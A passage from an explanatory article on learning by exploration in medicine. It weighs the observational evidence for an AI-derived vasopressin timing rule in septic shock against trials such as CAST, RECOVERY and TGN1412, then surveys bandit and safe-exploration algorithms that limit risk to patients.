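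The weights can also be very uneven. Suppose doctors have a 5% chance of starting vasopressin in any hour, and the rule is deterministic. A patient whose doctors start it in the fourth hour, when the rule would, has a weight of 1 / (0.95³ × 0.05), or about 23. A patient who goes 20 hours without vasopressin, in line with the rule, has a weight of about 2.8. If the doctors start an hour early or late, the weight is zero. In OVISS, 2,362 patients received vasopressin and would also have received it under the rule, but the doctors started it in the hour the rule recommended for only 338 of them.

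By this method, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors' decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. Among the 628 test patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

The second evaluation compared hours when doctors did what the rule advised with hours when they did not. The researchers weighted the data to balance recorded differences between patients. In the outside hospitals, matching the rule's advice was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of these patients died. As a rough guide, the same odds ratio would lower a 41% risk to about 36%. If matching the rule's advice caused that reduction, it would save about one patient in 20.

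### Why agreement with the rule can mislead

An odds ratio like this can arise even if vasopressin does nothing. Suppose 1,000 patients have an attentive medical team and 30% of them die, while another 1,000 with the same recorded condition have a less attentive team and 40% die. The attentive team's decisions agree with the rule for 750 patients, and the other team's for 250. Of the 1,000 patients whose treatment agrees with the rule, 325 die, compared with 375 of the other 1,000. The odds ratio is 0.80 solely because of the difference between the teams.

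Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention. They also had no data on where the infection was or how soon doctors brought it under control. The Bottom Line adds heart scans and the patient's response to fluids to the list of missing data, and both can influence a doctor's decision.

To measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be, the researchers calculated an E-value. For a common outcome such as death in this study, the usual approximation first converts the odds ratio to a risk ratio by taking its square root. Then

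R = 1 / √0.81 = 1.11

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A factor could therefore explain the whole association if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and improved survival by a similar ratio. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically non-significant. Good care could plausibly have an effect of that size.

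The researchers also ran two tests for false associations. In the first, agreement with the rule did not predict whether patients died in an odd or an even hour. Better care would not affect that either, so this test doesn't rule out better care as an explanation. The second test is more useful. A policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began, whatever the patient's condition, was not associated with lower mortality. If early vasopressin were mainly a sign of a good hospital, this policy should have looked beneficial too.

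Other checks weakened the result, and doctors would want a rule for a life-saving drug to hold up under them. When the researchers added hospital and intensive-care characteristics in the Pennsylvania dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01. The result also lost statistical significance when the program made decisions every two hours instead of every hour, or when the researchers changed the weights in the reward.

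Following a different rule can also be associated with lower mortality. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin only when norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. Of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% died, compared with 52.6% of the others. Yet the OVISS rule would often violate this protocol by starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose.

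The two results do not entirely conflict. In about two thirds of the cases where doctors broke the protocol, they withheld vasopressin despite a high norepinephrine dose. The OVISS rule would probably also have called for vasopressin in many of those cases. But de Nadal warns that differences between patients may explain the result, since doctors may break the protocol because a patient is unusually ill.

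### What randomised trials found

Random assignment removes hidden differences between groups of patients, except those due to chance. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), a favourable commentary from the European intensive-care society (ESICM), notes that the two largest earlier trials of vasopressin found no survival benefit. Those trials did not settle when to start the drug, so the OVISS rule could still have been right about timing.

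A large randomised trial, reported in autumn 2026, found that starting vasopressin earlier in septic shock did not improve mortality or other outcomes, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026). Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals.

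The trial is probably VASSPR, whose design matches these reports. University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a study that compares a lower and a higher norepinephrine threshold for adding vasopressin, with groups of patients switching between the two over time. BiotechHunter's registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, gives the lower threshold as 0.1 µg/kg/min but lists a planned enrollment of only 2,050 patients.

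This is evidence against the simplest reading of OVISS, that most patients would benefit from earlier vasopressin. If earlier treatment reduced mortality from 41% to 36%, a trial that randomly assigned 3,959 individual patients would have about a 90% chance of detecting the reduction. That chance is somewhat lower if the trial assigns groups instead of individuals, or if doctors don't always follow the assigned threshold.

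The trial does not rule out a benefit from the OVISS rule, which considers more than the norepinephrine dose and might identify the patients and hours for which vasopressin helps. But the rule recommends the drug for 87% of patients, so any advantage would have to come mostly from choosing the right hour, and the result was not significant when the program worked in two-hour steps.

No trial of the OVISS rule appears to have begun by December 2026. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes a randomised trial at the Cleveland Clinic in which a computer alert prompts doctors to consider vasopressin, but that trial compares early with standard treatment and does not use the OVISS rule.

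## The harm of never exploring and how medical trials limit risk

Hospital records suggested that giving vasopressin earlier would save lives, and it took an experiment on patients to show that it probably doesn't. If nobody were allowed to explore, mistakes like this would go uncorrected, and patients would keep dying from treatments that doctors trust but have never tested. This harm is a serious objection to the argument against exploration, and there are well-documented examples of it in medicine.

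### A trusted treatment that killed patients

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the extra beats, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. This was reasonable, but nobody knew whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

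Investigators ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to answer that question. They recruited 2,309 patients with frequent extra beats but few or no symptoms. They looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's extra beats, found one for 1,727 patients, and randomly assigned these patients to their drug or a placebo. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

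The drugs therefore killed about one in every 21 patients who took them. A doctor with 20 such patients would probably have seen one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs, and one or none without them. No single death would have looked suspicious because all these patients had damaged hearts, and the heart monitors showed that the drugs were suppressing the extra beats.

By the same comparison, the drugs caused about 37 deaths in the trial. But doctors were already prescribing such drugs, and for every 10,000 similar patients they treated for ten months, about 480 more would have died than without the drugs. A learner that falls back on the doctors' existing policy assumes that this policy is acceptable. Here the policy was unsafe, because the drugs were more dangerous than leaving the extra heartbeats untreated.

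Doctors may also have applied the results of CAST too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they came to avoid flecainide in several heart conditions that the trial did not cover. If the drug would help some of those patients, avoiding it without testing it also does harm.

### A useful drug that guidelines discouraged

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many guidelines advised against steroids, although China recommended them for severe cases. Steroids reduce inflammation, which might protect the lungs, but they can also weaken the body's defences against infection.

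The RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, a common steroid, at 176 British health service organisations. The investigators randomly assigned 2,104 patients to take 6 mg a day for up to ten days and 4,321 to receive usual care alone (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). The table shows how many died within 28 days.

| Breathing support at the start | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
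| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone saved about one in eight of the ventilated patients. Among patients who needed no breathing support, the death rate was higher with the drug than without it, though this difference could be due to chance. A rule of giving steroids to everybody would therefore have been too broad, but many more patients would have died if doctors had ruled steroids out.

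The main obstacle to learning the effect of steroids from records was confounding, not missing data. Doctors had given steroids to as many as half the patients in some groups, but they had chosen who received them. RECOVERY avoided this problem by assigning the drug at random. The first patient joined on March 19, 2020, and the investigators announced the result less than three months later, on June 16, according to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

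### How a learner gets stuck for good

A learner that never explores can settle on a worse action because it stops trying the better one. This happened in some of Russo and colleagues' simulations of a greedy learner.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two actions that succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average. There is a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance that the better action fails on its first trial and the worse one succeeds. The learner then takes the worse action forever, because the better action's average stays at 0 and the worse action's average, which includes one success, can never fall to 0.

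Over a million rounds, that learner loses about 800,000 successes. Averaged over all runs, including the lucky ones, this accident still causes a loss of about 8,000. Lai and Robbins's benchmark for a learner that explores well is a loss of about 6.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when this can happen. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 80%, but the learner's assumptions allow for B curing only 40%. The learner can then wrongly rate A as better, and no number of patients treated with A will reveal the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues call a false model that fits the results in this way a "decoy". They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each action has some chance, possibly very small, of taking the inferior action forever. Their main proof assumes a finite number of possible models.

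If no decoy exists, the greedy learner's regret grows only logarithmically with time. For example, the learner might know in advance that the two cure rates add up to 140%. Once it has seen that A cures 60%, it can work out that B cures 80% and switch. Doctors seldom have such information. Before CAST, their observations of treated patients were consistent with the belief that the drugs helped.

### Equipoise, consent and stopping rules

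Under the principle of equipoise, medical researchers may compare treatments only when competent doctors are genuinely uncertain which is better for the patients in the trial. The RECOVERY trial applied this principle to each patient. If a doctor thought a patient definitely needed dexamethasone or definitely should not have it, that patient did not enter the comparison. The investigators left out 17% of the 11,303 patients they recruited, either for this reason or because the hospital had no dexamethasone available. Equipoise therefore limits both the actions a trial can explore and the situations in which it can explore them.

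Consent means that the person who bears the risk agrees to it after learning what it involves. In RECOVERY, a legal representative could agree for a patient who was too ill to consent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) recommends telling volunteers everything about a trial's design except which treatment they will get. Consent partly answers the moral objection that benefits to later patients do not compensate someone who dies in an experiment, because a volunteer has chosen to take a risk for others. This answer does not apply to a car that experiments near pedestrians, who have not agreed to take part.

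A stopping rule states in advance which results will end the trial. For early trials in healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* requires researchers to stop giving the drug after one serious reaction that it may have caused, or after two severe but less serious reactions in the same group.

A trial of very ill patients can't stop at the first death, because some patients will die on any treatment. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* reports that an independent committee examined the interim results of the RECOVERY trial. Such committees need strong evidence before they stop a trial. If a committee compared two equally good drugs five times during a trial and stopped at the first difference significant at the 5% level, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping because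 of a chance difference.

### Raising the dose step by step

In early trials of cancer drugs, researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) defines it as the dose that causes unacceptable side effects in a chosen proportion of patients. Researchers have to approach this dose from below, without giving many patients too much.

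One method, escalation with overdose control, caps the estimated probability of an overdose. The next patient gets the highest dose that satisfies

P(dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, given the results so far) ≤ α

A trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib used a cap of 25%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. The method works like this:

1. The researchers list the possible relationships between dose and side effects and state how likely each one is.
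2. They give a few patients the highest dose that the cap allows.
3. They wait for side effects and update the probabilities.
4. They recalculate the chance of an overdose at each dose and choose the next dose.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The possible doses are 10, 20 and 40 mg, and researchers will accept serious side effects in up to 30% of patients. They consider three possibilities equally likely at the start:

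| Maximum tolerated dose | Risk at 10 mg | Risk at 20 mg | Risk at 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 mg | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 40 mg | 5% | 10% | 30% |

A dose of 20 mg is too high only in the first case, so the chance that it is an overdose starts at one in three. This is above the 25% cap, so the first three patients get 10 mg. The probability that none of them has serious side effects is 0.7³ = 0.34 in the first case, 0.9³ = 0.73 in the second and 0.95³ = 0.86 in the third. If none does, the probability of the first case falls to 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.73 + 0.86), or 18%. This is below the cap, so the next three patients can get 20 mg.

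| Results so far | Chance 20 mg is too high | Chance 40 mg is too high | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 10 mg |
| 3 patients at 10 mg, no side effects | 18% | 56% | 20 mg |
| The same, then 3 at 20 mg with no side effects | 5% | 32% | 20 mg |
| The same, then 3 more at 20 mg with no side effects | 1% | 17% | 40 mg |
| 3 at 10 mg with no side effects, then 1 of 3 affected at 20 mg | 20% | 68% | 20 mg |
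| 3 at 10 mg with no side effects, then 2 of 3 affected at 20 mg | 44% | 92% | 10 mg |

UCB1 would have tried all three doses in its first three rounds. The capped method can reach an untried dose more safely because results at one dose are informative about the next. Real trials usually replace the short list of cases with a smooth curve. *GUIP1*, which describes software for such trials, gives the original version, in which the risk of side effects at dose x is

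exp(a₀ + a₁x) / (1 + exp(a₀ + a₁x))

with a₁ positive, so the risk always rises with the dose.

The cap limits the chance that a dose is too high, but an acceptable dose can still harm patients. In the example, three in ten patients have serious side effects at the maximum tolerated dose. Someone with advanced cancer may accept that risk, but the European Medicines Agency considers this approach inappropriate for healthy volunteers. Wheeler and colleagues also warn that some versions of the method can recommend "incoherent" escalation, which means raising the dose straight after a patient has a toxic reaction.

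The example also assumes that 10 mg is not too high. Before the first patient takes the drug, only laboratory and animal studies can support that assumption.

### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody designed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by activating T cells, a type of immune cell. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men became the first people to receive it, at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London. Their dose was one five-hundredth of the dose that had appeared safe in monkeys (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

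The first man's infusion began at 8 a.m. and the sixth man's at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society. Symptoms began one to two hours after the men received the drug, and by midnight all six needed intensive care. The drug had set off a massive release of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. All six had multiple organ failure, as the BMJ's *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* reports, and some suffered permanent injury. According to *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 article on antibody design, scientists later attributed the misleading animal results partly to differences between human and monkey T cells.

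The researchers had planned to raise the dose in four steps, from 0.1 to 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, with a new group of eight volunteers at each step. Six would get the drug and two a placebo. They planned to observe each group for at least 14 days before treating the next, but they gave the men in the first group their infusions an average of only 12 minutes apart.

Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already reacting when the sixth received the drug. This is barely possible given the times reported by the Royal Statistical Society. Those times also suggest that waiting two hours after the first infusion would probably have spared the other five men. The society found no compelling reason to treat volunteers at the same time, apart from speed, cost, convenience and less variable measurements. It recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems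 to appear.

Documents submitted before the trial mentioned the risk of a harmful release of cytokines but rated it as low. The ethics committee that approved the trial did not question the plan to dose eight people within two hours.

### Staggered dosing and its limits

A British expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated the trial. It recommended that researchers testing higher-risk drugs give the first dose to one person and watch for any reaction before treating anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

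The European Medicines Agency issued its guideline on early drug trials in 2007, and a revision took effect in February 2018. Under the guideline, one person in every group should normally receive the drug first, including each time the dose goes up, a practice called sentinel dosing. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive it at the same time. The researchers then observe them for a period that depends on the drug and review the data before treating the rest of the group. For healthy volunteers, the starting dose should normally be too low to have the drug's intended effect.

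These rules limit how many people are harmed after the first volunteer, but they do not make the first dose safer for that volunteer. They work best when a reaction is quick and common, as with TGN1412. If a drug harms one person in ten, the first volunteer will escape harm nine times out of ten, and the others will then get the drug too.

Staggered dosing and stopping rules can also fail to prevent delayed harm. Attarwala describes trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and the first examinations found no liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and the investigators stopped the drug for everybody. Seven more patients still developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they had liver transplants.

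### Trials that learn like bandits

Once several treatments have passed early safety tests, researchers can compare them using response-adaptive randomisation, a method closer to a bandit algorithm. They change the chances of receiving each treatment as results come in, so that more patients get the promising ones. In *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have been slower to adopt this method than other adaptive methods.

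StratosPHere 2, a recent rare-disease trial, has two treatment groups and a control group. *Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials* describes the rule on which its design builds. After each stage, the researchers calculate p, the probability that a treatment works better than the control. They then divide new patients between the two treatments in proportion to

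p^γ

where γ controls how strongly the results influence the allocation. Suppose p is 0.8 for one treatment and 0.4 for the other. With γ at 0, both get the same number of new patients. With γ at 1, the first gets twice as many as the second, and with γ at 2, four times as many. The rule can also send more patients to the control group if it falls behind the larger treatment group, which keeps the comparison useful.

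This resembles Thompson sampling, but the trial explores only among treatments that regulators and an ethics committee have already accepted for these patients. A bad early result may therefore move patients to a less effective treatment, but not to an untested one.

Other trials apply the idea over several rounds of treatment. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (Norwood, Yau and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast cancer trial in which patients can now receive up to three treatments. They move to the next only if the current one has not worked well enough, so nobody has to give up a successful treatment for the experiment.

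Adaptive allocation also has disadvantages. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a 2025 guide, says that fixed chances of assignment may be preferable when a trial compares only two groups. Giving more participants the better treatment can also increase the total number of participants the trial needs.

### When differences between patients are enough

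A learner can sometimes avoid getting stuck without exploring on purpose. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a greedy learner that sees a description of each patient and chooses the treatment with the best predicted outcome for that patient.

Suppose drug A works better for patients older than 60 and drug B for younger ones, and the difference grows the further a patient's age is from 60. Misleading early results reverse the learner's estimates, so it gives A to younger patients and B to older ones. Both groups do badly, and the learner corrects its estimates. It never tries a drug just to learn about it, but it keeps getting data on both drugs because patients' ages vary.

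Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy learner's regret then grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, which is the best possible rate. Their theorem has several conditions:

- There are only two actions.
- The average outcome of each action is a weighted sum of the patient's features, or a standard transformation of such a sum.
- Patients arrive independently from the same population, and their features and the weights are bounded.
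- The two actions are nearly tied for only a small share of patients.
- Patients are diverse enough that, whatever the learner currently believes, each action looks best for a varied group of them.

To make the last condition precise, let X be the list of a patient's features. For every possible list of weights u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ × 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

must be at least some fixed positive number λ₀. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the patients for whom one action looks at least as good as the other. The eigenvalue condition means that these patients still vary in every direction, so the learner can estimate the effect of every feature. It follows that each action looks best for at least a share λ₀ / x² of patients, where x is the largest possible length of X.

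This condition must also hold for the true weights, so each treatment must be better for some patients. It therefore excludes a drug that is worse for everyone, which is the kind doctors most need to identify. The condition also fails if the model includes a constant term, as most regression models do, because one treatment can then look better for every patient.

In a simulated bidding task in *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024), a greedy learner did well when the situations were diverse. When they were not, it did about as badly as a program that always bid zero. Bastani and colleagues cite a test on 524 real datasets in which the greedy method beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400. Jedor and colleagues doubt that the diversity condition holds in many practical problems. They instead prove that a greedy learner can do well when there are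 very many actions and a good share are nearly as good as the best.

Because a doctor may not know whether the conditions hold, Bastani and colleagues also propose a method called Greedy-First. It starts out greedy and checks whether the data on each treatment remain varied enough. If they don't, it switches to a standard exploring algorithm, or the doctor can drop the poorly tested treatment instead.

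Neither method prevents dangerous trials. In the example with drugs A and B, patients got the wrong drug because the learner was mistaken, and they would have been no better off if it had been experimenting. The theorem limits only regret, so it does not protect against a catastrophe.

### What the objection shows

Banning all exploration would also cause harm. Treatments already in use can be unsafe, and a ban would stop doctors from finding out which ones are. Patients would have stayed on encainide and flecainide, and ventilated patients would have died while doctors argued about whether steroids helped.

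Neither CAST nor RECOVERY tried every available action, so they do not justify unrestricted exploration. RECOVERY tested a familiar drug at one modest dose, 6 mg, and only in patients whose doctors saw no clear reason for or against giving it. An epsilon-greedy learner in the same hospitals, free to choose any dose, would eventually have given 600 mg to some patients, including some whose doctors knew that even 6 mg was dangerous for them.

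## Algorithms that explore only within limits

Researchers have designed algorithms that explore only within a stated limit, much as some cancer trials cap the chance of an overdose. The algorithms differ in what they limit, and some could still give a patient 600 mg of dexamethasone.

### Three safety requirements

Suppose a hospital is about to treat 1,000 patients with a drug whose standard dose harms 1% of them. The hospital wants to try stronger doses and sets a limit of 2%. That limit could mean three different things:

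- **Acceptable on average:** the expected number of harmed patients is at most 20.
- **Acceptable with high probability over the whole run:** there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 20 patients come to harm.
- **Acceptable at every step:** no patient gets a dose with a risk above 2%.

Three hypothetical plans assign doses to 1,000 patients. Plan A has a 10% chance of giving all of them a dose that harms 10% of people, and otherwise gives them all the standard dose. Plan B gives five patients a dose with a 60% risk of harm and the rest the standard dose. Plan C gives 500 patients a dose with a 1.5% risk of harm and the rest the standard dose.

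| Plan | Expected number harmed | Chance of harming more than 20 | Highest risk to any patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 13 | 2% | 60% |
| C | 12.5 | 2% | 1.5% |

Plan A is acceptable only on average, because one time in ten it harms about 100 people. Plan B is acceptable both on average and over the whole run, but it exposes five patients to 30 times the permitted risk. Only plan C is acceptable at every step. But a limit on each step does not always control the total. If every patient got a dose with a risk of exactly 2%, the hospital would harm more than 20 of them about 44% of the time.

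Researchers often express the average requirement as a constrained Markov decision process. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost added alongside the reward. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the safety budget. As Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keeping cost and reward separate prevents a learner from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour. But the learner can use up the budget in any way it likes, so a budget of 20 harmed patients would allow all three plans. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, add that most guarantees for these problems hold only after the learner has settled on a policy, or only in expectation.

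### Conservative bandits

Baseline methods define safety by comparison with a policy already in use. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The learner must therefore satisfy

total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

for every t, where μ₀ is the average reward of the default action and α is 0.1. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the learner's budget.

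If the default action earns 0.5 on average, each round of it adds 0.05 to the budget. A trial that earns nothing takes away 0.45. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, works like this:

1. It finds the action that an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would take.
2. It calculates what the budget would be if every action other than the default had earned only its lower confidence bound. An untried action counts as earning zero.
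3. If that budget is not negative, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default.

In this example, the learner takes the default action for nine rounds and tries something new in the tenth. A simpler method saves up its whole budget before exploring, which multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 here. Conservative UCB only adds a term to the regret, and Wu and colleagues prove that some such addition is unavoidable.

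The method assumes that average rewards cannot fall below zero. The learner can estimate the default's average reward if it is not given at the start. The guarantee then holds throughout the run with a probability that the designer chooses. The guarantee covers expected rewards, so a company could still run out of money through bad luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives.

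Neither version limits how bad a single round can be. In the example, after 9,000 rounds of the default, the learner can receive zero reward for 1,000 rounds in a row without violating the constraint. A fatal crash would count as one round with zero reward, so the constraint would allow one after nine ordinary journeys. Liaw and Plaut observe that methods of this kind generally assume a limit on the harm done in any one round and a known gap between the baseline and the safety limit. These assumptions allow the learner to keep exploring aggressively some of the time.

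*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every action must have at least (1 − α) times the baseline's expected reward in that round. High rewards in earlier rounds can no longer make up for a bad trial. Under this rule, a learner in an ordinary bandit problem could never try anything new, because an untried action might give no reward. The rule is workable here because the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, so trying one action gives information about others.

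Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, use the same kind of structure for a separate safety limit, such as the load a power grid can carry. Suppose the load is an unknown weight times the setting the learner chooses. If the weight is known to be at most 5 and the load must not exceed 10, every setting up to 2 is safe. The learner first tries settings in that range at random. Once it is confident that the weight is at most 2, it can use settings up to 5.

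Staying within limits can slow learning. If the best action is a known distance inside the limit, regret grows roughly like T^(1/2), as it would without the limit. If the best action is exactly on the limit, the guarantee on regret weakens to about T^(2/3), the same rate as for a learner that is penalized each time it switches actions.

### Collecting data without losing too much reward

A baseline can also help fill gaps in recorded data. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) design a fixed policy that tries every action as often as possible while earning at least a fraction α of the baseline's expected reward. They assume only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

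In one example, the baseline policy takes three actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the new policy must earn at least 80% as much reward. If only one action earns any reward, the new policy meets this limit only if it takes that action at least 80% as often as the baseline does. Any of the three could be that action, so their minimum probabilities are 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 0.2 to distribute among them.

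| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Required minimum | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Uniform mixing | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 |
| Better design | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Uniform mixing follows the baseline 55% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Picking at random more often would push action 3 below its minimum probability. The better design starts with every action at its minimum and adds the remaining 0.2 of probability to whichever action has the lowest probability. It first raises action 1 from 0.08 to 0.24, then raises actions 1 and 2 together to 0.26. In 10,000 rounds, the least-tried action gets about 2,600 trials instead of 2,050, which reduces the standard error of its estimated reward by about 11%.

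This is an improvement for the online platforms Zhu and Kveton have in mind, but it would kill more patients in a hospital where one treatment is lethal. Suppose action 1 kills every patient and the other two save everyone. Under the baseline, 90% of patients survive. Under the better design, 74% survive, so deaths rise from 10% to 26%, but the guarantee still holds because it requires only 72% to survive.

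The design can also give patients treatments that doctors refuse to use. If the baseline probabilities were 0, 0.4 and 0.6, it would give the first treatment to a fifth of the patients. Conservative UCB has a similar flaw because, like UCB1, it tries every action, though it waits until its budget allows. Neither the design nor Conservative UCB protects against an action that is fatal the first time someone takes it.

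### Expanding a safe set

At every step, safe-set methods let the learner take only actions known to be acceptable. The learner starts with a few such actions and adds others only when the evidence shows that they are acceptable too. The best-known early method is SafeOpt. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended it to handle several safety limits separate from performance, because a robot's fastest settings are often not its safest.

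Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first expand the safe set and then look for the best action inside it. Their method, StageOpt, adds a new setting x′ if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(x) is the lower confidence bound on the safety score at x, d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings, and h is the lowest acceptable score. L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. Even if the score falls as fast as L allows from x to x′, it will still be acceptable at x′.

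Suppose a doctor is adjusting an electrical stimulator, and the patient rates the comfort of each current from 0 to 10. The lowest acceptable score is 4, and the score can change by at most 1.5 per milliamp (mA).

| Current tested | Lower bound on comfort | Highest current certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mA | 7 | 4 mA |
| 4 mA | 5.5 | 5 mA |
| 5 mA | 4.3 | 5.2 mA |

The steps get smaller as the score approaches the limit. To expand the set of safe settings quickly, StageOpt identifies the settings whose test results might show that more settings are safe, then tests the one with the most uncertain score.

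Before it starts, the learner needs a safe setting, the value of L and a limit on how irregular the score can be. If these are correct, then with high probability it never uses an unsafe setting, and it gets close to the best one it can reach safely. But it can't reach safe settings that lie beyond a range of unsafe ones. If currents between 6 and 7 mA are painful and 8 mA would be the best treatment, the learner will never try 8 mA.

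Setting L too low is more dangerous. If comfort can actually fall by 3 per mA, the score at 4 mA could be as low as 1, even though the learner has certified that current as safe.

A guarantee that holds only "with high probability" also allows more failures as more learners use the same method. Murali and colleagues allow a 5% chance of failure per run in their experiments. If a manufacturer deployed 1,000 such learners, 50 runs could break the limit even if every assumption were true.

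### Safe sets in spinal-cord stimulation

Doctors use spinal-cord stimulation to activate muscles in patients with spinal-cord injuries, and must choose among many electrode settings. Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better setting.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a similar experiment with a seated, relaxed patient. The experiment began with 132 stimulations at settings that therapists commonly use. The algorithm then recommended settings for 441 of the next 504 stimulations, to activate particular muscles but not others. A therapist chose the settings for the rest.

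The study had protections besides the algorithm. The researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, a hospital review board had approved the study, and therapists supervised every trial. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds, so a bad one would have ended quickly.

Brain stimulation leaves less room for error. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. Patients also differ in sensitivity, so a value of L based on one patient may be too low for another. In the paper's simulations, standard optimisation methods performed poorly when treatment effects were small, which is common in neurology and psychiatry. They too often tested the edges of the permitted range, which can include the strongest current.

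### Safe states need a way back

A car or a rover has to travel from one certified state to another, passing through the states in between, and it may be unable to return. Murali and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the safe-set inequality. The learner must be able to reach a new state from its current safe set and to get back without leaving the states it has certified.

CoLSafe-MDP estimates the safety of each state from a weighted average of nearby measurements. Earlier methods use Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Each CoLSafe-MDP update takes the same time however many measurements there are. The method needs a safe starting area, a known L and a complete model of where each action leads. A rover with an accurate map might have such a model, but a car among other drivers would not.

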